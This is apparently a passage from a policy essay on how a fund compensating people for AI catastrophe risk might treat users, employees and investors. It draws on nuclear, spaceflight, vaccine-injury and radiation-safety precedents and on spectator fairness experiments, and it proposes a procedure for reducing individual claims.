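The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers accidents at civilian nuclear plants. Congress later allowed regulators to make plant operators give up defences based on a claimant's behaviour in claims arising from an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which is roughly a large release of radiation that does substantial damage beyond the site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Form of indemnity agreement with licensees furnishing insurance policies* (2022) lists these defences, including contributory negligence and "Assumption of the risk".

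After an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, a man who bought electricity from the plant, owned shares in it and voted for the governor who supported it could claim on the same terms as a neighbour who had campaigned to close it. This is the clearest precedent for ignoring whether people use AI, invest in it or vote for it when compensating them for harm from AI.

There are exceptions for people who deliberately injure themselves or who intentionally and wrongfully cause the accident. The operator can also object if a claimant failed to take reasonable steps to limit the damage afterwards. None of these would affect an ordinary AI user. They might not affect a reckless AI executive either, because he risks a catastrophe without intending one.

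The waiver doesn't apply to people who work at the site in connection with the activity that caused the accident if workers' compensation covers them instead. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes an exception for a builder who handles no nuclear material and works only on a new reactor that has no operating licence. If an older reactor next door has an accident, he counts as a member of the public. By the same logic, an electrician wiring a new data centre shouldn't count as an AI developer.

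The Price-Anderson Act leaves reactor workers' claims to workers' compensation, which is fair only because workers' compensation pays them. AI engineers probably couldn't rely on workers' compensation for a catastrophe that struck everyone, so a fund that excluded them in the same way would leave them with nothing.

The Act also has serious limits as a model. A claimant must still sue or settle, and the defendant can dispute the cause and size of the loss, as FindLaw's *Scope and purpose* (2025) explains for the Energy Department's parallel rule. The waivers apply only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that damage off the site is substantial (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2011). The Commission decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island didn't qualify. People who live for decades beside a reactor that never fails receive nothing under the Act for the danger.

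US nuclear rules make companies share the cost of one another's accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* (2026) requires the owner of a large reactor to have $500 million of insurance. The owner may also have to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor towards an accident at another company's plant. AI developers could share the cost of compensation in the same way, so a fund would not have to decide which company had endangered a particular subscriber.

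### Space passengers and people on the ground

American law treats participants much more harshly in commercial spaceflight. Before a passenger flies, the operator must tell her in writing that she could die, that the vehicle has unknown hazards, and that the government has not certified it as safe. She must have a chance to ask questions and consent in writing to that particular flight. She also waives her claims against the US government. States including Virginia and Florida protect the operator from most claims by passengers who have signed a warning, but not from claims of gross negligence.

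Bystanders have not waived their right to sue if a rocket injures them or damages their property, and the operator must carry insurance for such claims. The Federal Aviation Administration also limits the risk that each launch may pose to the public. Any one person's chance of death or serious injury may not exceed one in a million, and the expected number of casualties among the public as a whole may not exceed one per 10,000 launches. The agency sets no equivalent limit for passengers, and Congress has repeatedly extended restrictions on the agency's power to regulate their safety.

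AI developers may find this arrangement attractive because it suggests that adults can accept a serious risk of death for the sake of an exciting technology. But a space passenger can avoid the risk of the flight by staying at home. If she flies once, returns safely and is then hit by debris from somebody else's launch, she is a member of the public again and her waiver doesn't cover the injury. An AI subscriber is always a member of the public with respect to extinction, because she can't avoid that risk by not subscribing.

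The limits for the public are a more useful precedent than the waiver. A 1% risk of extinction is 10,000 times the limit for one person from one launch. It also means 83 million expected deaths, about 830 billion times the limit for the public as a whole. The agency wrote these limits for rockets, whose record of failures allows more accurate risk estimates than anyone can make for AI. Even so, the 1% estimate would have to be at least 10,000 times too high for a bystander's exposure to meet the limit for one person.

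### People injured by vaccines

Vaccine recipients also accept a medical risk they could usually refuse, but they can still claim compensation. Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, Americans injured by a covered vaccine can be paid from a fund financed by a tax on vaccines. They needn't show that the manufacturer did anything wrong. If the injury appears in an official table and begins within the listed time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. As enacted, the law paid $250,000 for a death.

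One explanation is that vaccination protects other people. Vaccinating a child against measles exposes the child to a very small risk and makes an outbreak less likely for everyone. It would be unfair to leave the family with the cost of a rare injury while their neighbours enjoyed the protection. Many states also require vaccinations for school, so parents aren't choosing entirely freely.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the programme also covers tetanus vaccines, and tetanus doesn't spread from person to person. Congress also worried that lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. It required injured people to claim from the fund before they could sue. AI companies could propose a similar bargain, paying into a fund in return for some protection from lawsuits.

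The law treats one group of bystanders like participants. Oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can occasionally spread from a vaccinated child and cause polio in someone else. That person can claim from the same programme as the child. Congress did not make the amount depend on whether the claimant had chosen the vaccine.

Using a chatbot doesn't protect anyone from an AI catastrophe, so subscribers can't claim the special consideration that vaccine recipients deserve. Safety researchers have a better case because their work may reduce the danger to everybody. But the work doesn't add to their own risk of extinction, whereas a vaccinated child takes on a risk of injury. Researchers may earn a salary or a prize for their work, but it doesn't increase what they are owed for being exposed to AI risk.

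### Higher limits for people who take part

Some regulators let workers face more danger than the public. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice many countries follow, recommended in 2007 that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts of radiation a year, averaged over five years. Its limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year. The limit for workers is higher partly because they are adults who are trained and monitored, while the public includes children and people who don't know they are being exposed.

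The Commission does not apply the higher limit for workers to a worker's fetus. Once a woman has told her employer that she is pregnant, the Commission recommends keeping the additional dose to the fetus to about 1 millisievert for the rest of the pregnancy. This gives the fetus roughly the same protection as a member of the public, because it did not choose the work. Patients have no dose limit. A doctor may give a cancer patient a dose that would be unacceptable for a bystander, because the patient expects to benefit and can refuse.

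In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that a risk of death from work activities of more than one in 1,000 a year is generally intolerable for workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society, it suggested a limit of one in 10,000 a year. It regards a risk of one in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both groups.

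An AI engineer could reasonably face more danger than the public from something confined to her laboratory. But separate limits for workers and the public can't work for extinction. A 1% risk of extinction spread evenly over ten years is about one in 1,000 a year, which is the British limit for workers and ten times the limit for the public. The company can't expose its staff to that risk without exposing everyone else, so it would have to meet the public limit for its staff as well.

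The Health and Safety Executive also has a stricter rule for disasters, which suggests treating an accident that could kill 50 or more people at once as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The same AI risk is five times as frequent as that limit and would kill 8.3 billion people. The rule is a guideline for industrial sites, and the agency allows exceptions, but it is hard to see why a weaker rule should apply to a much larger disaster.

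The higher dose limit for radiation workers does not reduce their claim to compensation. British nuclear employers and trade unions run a scheme for workers who develop cancer after being exposed to radiation. It makes partial payments when there is at least a 20% chance that radiation at work caused the disease, and full payments at 50%. A worker with a larger dose is more likely to be paid, even if the dose was within the limit and he accepted the job.

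### Starr's thousandfold difference

The best-known evidence that people accept more danger when they choose it comes from *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), by the American engineer Chauncey Starr. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with estimates of the benefits people received from activities such as skiing, hunting, flying and using electricity. He concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that brought the same benefit.

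Starr assumed that society had learned by trial and error to strike an acceptable balance between risks and benefits. He therefore inferred what people found acceptable from the risks they already ran. But people may run a risk because they don't know about it, can't afford to avoid it or have no say. Harry Otway and Jerome Cohen reanalysed his data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on his assumptions and methods.

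In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's assumption that existing risks are the ones people want by asking people directly. In Eugene, Oregon, 76 members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses rated 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought many of the existing risks were too high. They were willing to accept more risk from voluntary activities, but also from activities that were familiar, well understood or under a person's own control. The sample was small and not typical of Americans, but the results were enough to cast doubt on Starr's assumption.

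Slovic and colleagues later suggested that much of the apparent objection to involuntary risks might be an objection to things that often come with them, such as unfairness or potential catastrophe. A failed dam can drown a town, for example, whereas skiing accidents kill people one or two at a time. If Slovic and colleagues are right, people would demand far more protection from extinction than from skiing even if they had volunteered for both.

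A developer therefore shouldn't use Starr's figure to argue that users have accepted 1,000 times as much catastrophic risk as everyone else. Regulators set a much smaller gap between workers and the public. The limit for workers is 20 times the limit for the public in the radiation recommendations and ten times in the British guidance. Starr also measured risk per hour of exposure, and an hour spent using a chatbot is no more likely to end in extinction than an hour spent doing something else.

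### What explains the differences

Existing schemes treat participants badly when they could have avoided the danger entirely and took part for their own benefit. The schemes treat participants better when they faced more danger than other people or were doing something for other people.

| Participant | Could avoid the risk? | Faced more of it than bystanders? | Took part for others' benefit? | Treatment |
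|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium miner | In principle, but few knew of it | Yes | Yes, for national defence | Paid more than people downwind until 2025 |
| Soldier at a nuclear test | Not if ordered to attend | Yes | Yes, for national defence | Paid more than people downwind until 2025 |
| Nuclear plant worker | Yes, by taking another job | Yes | Partly | Paid through workers' compensation |
| Space passenger | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Gives up most claims |
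| Vaccine recipient | Usually | Yes | Often | Paid without proof of fault |
| AI subscriber | No | No | Rarely | No scheme yet |

The space passenger stands apart from the other participants in the existing schemes because she paid for an adventure, knew she might die and could have avoided the danger completely. Avoidability alone can't explain the pattern, since most vaccine recipients could also have said no. Extra exposure can't explain it either, because all the participants had it. An AI subscriber resembles the space passenger only in paying for something she wants.

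Most AI employees are no better able to avoid the risk than subscribers are. The chief scientist who could remove a tenth of the risk by resigning is a little more like the space passenger, though only for that tenth. The public has never agreed to treat AI companies' engineers as its servants, so they differ from the miners and soldiers, even though some would say that they too work for other people's benefit because AI may cure diseases. AI companies chose their own mission, whereas an elected government chose to make the bombs and later accepted responsibility for the people it had harmed.

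These schemes are weaker evidence of what is fair than their payment tables make them seem, because organised groups fought for many of their terms. The National Research Council describes how groups of miners and downwinders hired lobbyists and worked for years to change the law. People in Guam are still waiting for coverage, which a new bill would give them, according to *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), from Rep. Moylan's office. Users, employees and shareholders of AI companies could also organise to protect their payments, but the girl in Azerbaijan would find it much harder to get anyone in Washington to listen.

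## Deciding how much to reduce a claim

If a windfall fund divided $1 trillion equally among the world's 8.3 billion people, each would get about $120. The girl in Azerbaijan has a better claim than some others, such as the executives who chose to run the risk, but before reducing their shares, the fund should work out how much more she would get.

### What a reduction frees

Halving the shares of one billion AI users frees about $60 billion, or roughly $8 for each of the other 7.3 billion people. Excluding 20,000 employees of AI companies frees $2.4 million, or about a thirtieth of a cent each for everyone else.

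The fund would also have to pay to find out who the users are. People won't admit to being users if it costs them $60, so the fund would have to check non-users too. If a clerk costs $20 an hour and spends half an hour on each person, the checks would cost $83 billion, which is more than the reduction would free up.

Software could do part of this work for much less. Matching claimants to account records at 50 cents a person would cost about $4 billion. If a tenth of the users appealed and each appeal cost $100, that would add $10 billion, still leaving about $6 for each non-user. But account records show only that somebody used AI, which isn't a good enough reason to pay them less. To learn what a billion users had agreed to, the fund would again need clerks, who would have to spend more than half an hour on each user.

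Employees are easier to find but not to judge. If a fair hearing costs $500, the fund would spend $10 million on 20,000 hearings to save at most $2.4 million. In general, a check pays for itself only if

chance of proving a ground × amount the fund would then deduct > cost of the check

A $500 hearing can never pass this test if each claim is worth $120. If each claim is worth $100,000, the hearing passes whenever the chance of proving a ground for halving the claim is more than one in 100.

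| | Equal share of $120 | Equal share of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Freed by halving one billion users' shares | $60 billion | $50 trillion |
| Extra for each other person | $8 | $6,850 |
| Freed by excluding 20,000 employees | $2.4 million | $2 billion |
| Extra for each other person | A thirtieth of a cent | 24 cents |
| Cost of 20,000 hearings | $10 million | $10 million |

With payments this large, the cost of checking is no longer a reason to leave participants' claims unreduced, so the decision depends on whether there is a good ground for reducing them. Excluding employees would still barely benefit anyone else, so the only reason to do it would be that they don't deserve the money.

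Participation could matter less if the fund pays poorer people more. Suppose it gives $200 to each person in the poorer half of the world, which leaves about $41 for each person in the richer half. If all one billion users are in the richer half, halving their payments frees only $20 billion, or less than $3 for each other person. The sliding scale already gives each person in the poorer half $80 more than an equal share, ten times what halving users' payments would have added to that share.

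### A procedure for a single claim

Where the sums justify an inquiry, a fund could take these steps in order:

1. Start from the equal share, whatever the claimant uses, owns or does for a living.
2. Look for a specific ground and prove it. Four could carry weight: an explicit waiver, a direct request to a developer to take less care, a substantial and blameworthy contribution to the danger, and money already received for bearing the risk. The fund should have to show that the ground is more likely than not to apply. A claimant who says nothing loses nothing.
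3. Limit the reduction to what the ground covers. If a claimant waived her claim against one developer, deduct only that developer's part of the risk.
4. Use each fact once, even if it seems to support several grounds.
5. Stop at a floor, such as half the equal share.
6. Pay the floor immediately, give written reasons for holding back the rest, and let somebody who had no part in the decision hear any appeal.

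The reasons for having a floor are that even a reckless executive faces dangers that other companies create, and that a fund deciding millions of claims will get some badly wrong. No formula sets that floor at one half. The floor limits how much the fund can deduct, so it needn't stop anyone from refusing the money.

In the fourth step, it is easy to deduct the same amount twice. Suppose the chief scientist whose resignation would cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% was wrong to stay, and has also clearly waived any claim against the company, which is one of five that contribute equally to the risk. On a $100,000 claim, the waiver covers $20,000 and the scientist's own contribution comes to $10,000. But the scientist made that contribution through the company, so the $20,000 already includes the $10,000. Deducting both amounts would leave $70,000 and count the $10,000 twice, so the fund should deduct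 only the $20,000 and pay $80,000.

Most people with several roles are more like a teacher who pays $20 a month for a chatbot, has $10,000 of retirement savings in a Nasdaq-100 fund and voted for a candidate who promised faster AI. If the compensation fund deducted 10% of her $120 claim for each role, she would get $84. Under the procedure, she gets the full $120. Her subscription supplies five billionths of OpenAI's revenue, her savings bought about $75 of Anthropic's shares from people who already owned them, and the fund should ignore her vote. Even on a $100,000 claim, her contributions wouldn't justify deducting one cent.

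The same evidence may also apply to more than one of her roles. Suppose she once wrote online that she had read the warnings about extinction. An official who fills in a separate form for each role might count the post three times, as proof of what she knew as a customer, an investor and a voter. But the post is a single piece of evidence, and it shows that she knew about the danger, not that she agreed to bear it without compensation.

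### What people think is fair

Many people might object to a fund that paid AI users in full. Economists study similar judgments by asking uninvolved people, called spectators, to divide real money between two strangers. These experiments test whether people reduce compensation because of choices that made no difference, though they involve small sums and have nothing to do with AI or deadly risks.

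In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) studied people who had taken risks with money. Many participants cared only about whether everyone had started with the same opportunities, but most favoured some redistribution after the results were known. Many also distinguished inequalities that came from luck from those that came from different choices.

An unlucky gambler chose the gamble that lost her the money, but an AI user hasn't chosen the risk of extinction. *Luck, choice and responsibility* (Mollerstrom, Reme and Sørensen, 2015) reports laboratory experiments closer to the user's situation. People faced two independent kinds of luck and could control their exposure to only one. Some spectators evened out all the inequalities or none of them, but many of the others made compensation for uncontrollable bad luck depend on what the person had done about the controllable kind.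 They might also refuse to compensate someone for exposure to extinction because she had chosen to trust a chatbot with her tax return.

People can treat a choice as weakening someone's claim even when the choice is meaningless. *Choice and personal responsibility* (Cappelen, Fest and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 8,616 participants, including 5,757 members of the Norwegian public who acted as spectators online. In the basic version, a lottery gave one worker $8 and another nothing, and 78% of spectators split the money equally. This fell to 61% when each worker had to pick which colour of ball would win, although the choice couldn't improve anyone's chances and about four in five spectators said the workers had no control over their earnings. When the workers had to choose between the lottery and a guaranteed 25 cents, 58% of spectators split the money equally.

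An empty choice changed what roughly one spectator in five did, while most still shared equally. Cappelen, Fest and colleagues found no sign that confusion or hasty thinking explained the change, and concluded that people attach moral importance to the mere fact of choosing. But a worker who picked the losing colour would have won with the other one, whereas an AI user's risk of extinction would have been practically the same if she had never subscribed. The case for penalising her is therefore weaker than the case for penalising any worker in the experiment.

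People may also ignore the pressure behind a choice, which matters for employees whose bosses require them to use AI. As part of a study with about 9,000 respondents, Andre (2023), in *Shallow Meritocracy*, asked Americans to divide earnings between two workers, one paid 50 cents a task and the other 10 cents. Workers who knew they had the high rate did about three times as many tasks as those who knew they had the low one. Respondents rewarded effort the same way whether or not the workers had known their rates, although they understood that the rates affected how hard people worked.

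Spectators did compensate the badly paid worker when Andre told them what that particular worker would have done at the higher rate. An employer's written instruction to use AI could therefore help an employee's appeal. But Andre estimates that only 28% of people think rewards should depend on what workers would have done in equal circumstances, while 40% would reward what they actually did. Another 16% accept any inequality, and 15% always want equal pay.

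People may be more generous to those harmed by AI because developers create the risk, rather than nature. *Social Risk, Fairness Types, and Redistribution* (Bortolotti, Kölle and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,152 participants, some of whom chose between a safe 100 tokens and a gamble that paid 300 or nothing. In one version, a computer settled the gamble. In another, a third person could share 600 tokens equally with the gambler or keep them all. Spectators accepted 15% to 20% less inequality when a person decided. In that version, the most common type of spectator (32%) always compensated people who took the gamble and got nothing. A user harmed after trusting a developer to be careful might get the same sympathy.

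Good luck can be harder to notice when it comes as an opportunity. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2022) found in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* that spectators in a representative US sample redistributed less when luck affected workers' opportunities than when it affected their earnings directly. People may therefore think that an engineer who happened to study near an AI company deserves all her gains, and make too little allowance for a girl who never had that chance.

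A fund shouldn't set reductions by asking the public, because people disagree about what is fair and their answers vary with the details of the case. In the Norwegian experiment, spectators shared less when the workers had done nothing to earn the money. Andre found that people's idea of a fair reward depended partly on whether the workers' unequal circumstances had come about fairly. The experiments are more useful as a warning that the fund's own officials may feel a user deserves less and then look for grounds to reduce the claim.

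### Deterrence and past conduct

A reduction might be worthwhile if it discouraged people from adding to the danger. A possible loss of $60 many years from now won't deter someone who already pays $240 a year for a chatbot. A loss of $50,000 might, although some people would borrow a friend's account. If enough users left, AI companies would have less money and the risk might fall. This is the best argument for a large reduction, but it would also discourage people from using AI in beneficial ways, such as to understand a diagnosis. Charging developers for the risk would instead put pressure on the people who decide how much care to take.

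Excluding employees could do more harm than good if it drove out safety staff. Excluding all 20,000 employees would free $2 billion at $100,000 a claim. A safety researcher whose work saves 830,000 lives in expectation does $8.3 trillion of good at $10 million a life. If the exclusion had even a one-in-4,000 chance of making one such researcher quit, the expected loss would exceed the $2 billion. Few researchers, if any, have that much influence, and the exclusion might also drive out somebody who was making things worse. But those who would leave over it probably have the strongest consciences.

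No penalty can deter what people have already done. If a fund created in 2030 paid people less for using a chatbot in 2026, they could fairly reply that they would have cancelled if they had known it would reduce their payment. The US Superfund law of 1980 does apply retroactively, and can make companies pay to clean up waste they dumped before the law existed. But it applies to the people connected with the waste, not to everyone who bought the factory's products. A fund could similarly consider an executive's past decision to hide a dangerous test result, which was plainly wrong at the time. For ordinary users and staff, it should count only what they do after it publishes its rules.

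### Other ways to find the money

Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold a stake worth about $29 billion and have pledged to give away 80% of it. If all of that money went to the fund, it would provide about $20 for everyone on Earth, more than twice what each non-user would gain from halving a billion users' payments. The amount would depend on the share price and on the founders keeping their pledges, but the fund wouldn't have to investigate any claimants. It could also invite people to give up their own payments. If a tenth of the billion users did, everyone else would get about $1.50 more.

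A tax on gains would be more reliable. A one-off levy of 4% on Anthropic's $1.58 trillion value would raise about $63 billion, enough to cut the users' payments by slightly more than half. It would cost the teacher about $3 on her $75 of shares and each co-founder nearly $1.2 billion, and nobody would have to decide which of them was an investor in a morally important sense.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) makes a similar case for taxing gains in wages. In its model, AI raises the pay of workers whose skills complement it and cuts the pay of workers it can replace. Because total output grows, the government can tax the winners and pay the losers enough to leave everyone better off. The model assumes that people work just as much whatever the tax, so it can't show how high the tax could go before people worked less. The paper deals with lost wages rather than exposure to danger,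 but its tax depends on what people gained, not on why they took part.

The fund could also require developers to pay more. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, a firm with $5 trillion in profit in 2060 would pay 20% on about $2.3 trillion of it. Raising that rate to 23% would bring in about $70 billion more from that firm that year. If the rate also depended on how much danger the firm created, the firm would have a reason to create less.

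None of this would satisfy someone who thinks the head of an AI company shouldn't get the same $120 as the girl in Azerbaijan. The fund could arrange to pay the executive last at almost no cost.

### Finding mistakes

Someone reviewing a reduction can often spot a mistake without reopening the whole case.

| Error | Sign in the file |
|---|---|
| Treating use as consent | The only evidence is an account, a receipt or a click on "Agree" |
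| Treating knowledge as acceptance | The claimant read a warning, but nothing shows what she agreed to |
| Counting one fact twice | Removing one document would undo two reductions |
| Charging for the same risk twice | The shares of the company, its staff, its investors and its customers add up to more than 100% |
| Treating ordinary pay as compensation for risk | The deduction rises with the claimant's salary |
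| Judging people by their employer | A cook and a lead researcher lose the same amount |
| Punishing political opinions | The file mentions a vote, a party or a donation to a campaign |
| Punishing people without notice | The conduct is older than the rules, and nobody thought it wrong at the time |
| Spending more than the reduction frees | The officer's time costs more than the sum in dispute |

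The fund should also test its officers. Each month it could pick 1,000 decisions at random, hide the results and give the files to different officers. If the new figures often differ from the old ones, the payments depend too much on which officer handles the file. The fund could also make a copy of a subscriber's file that is identical except that she has never used AI. If an officer reduces her payment in the original but not in the copy, the officer is penalising her for subscribing.
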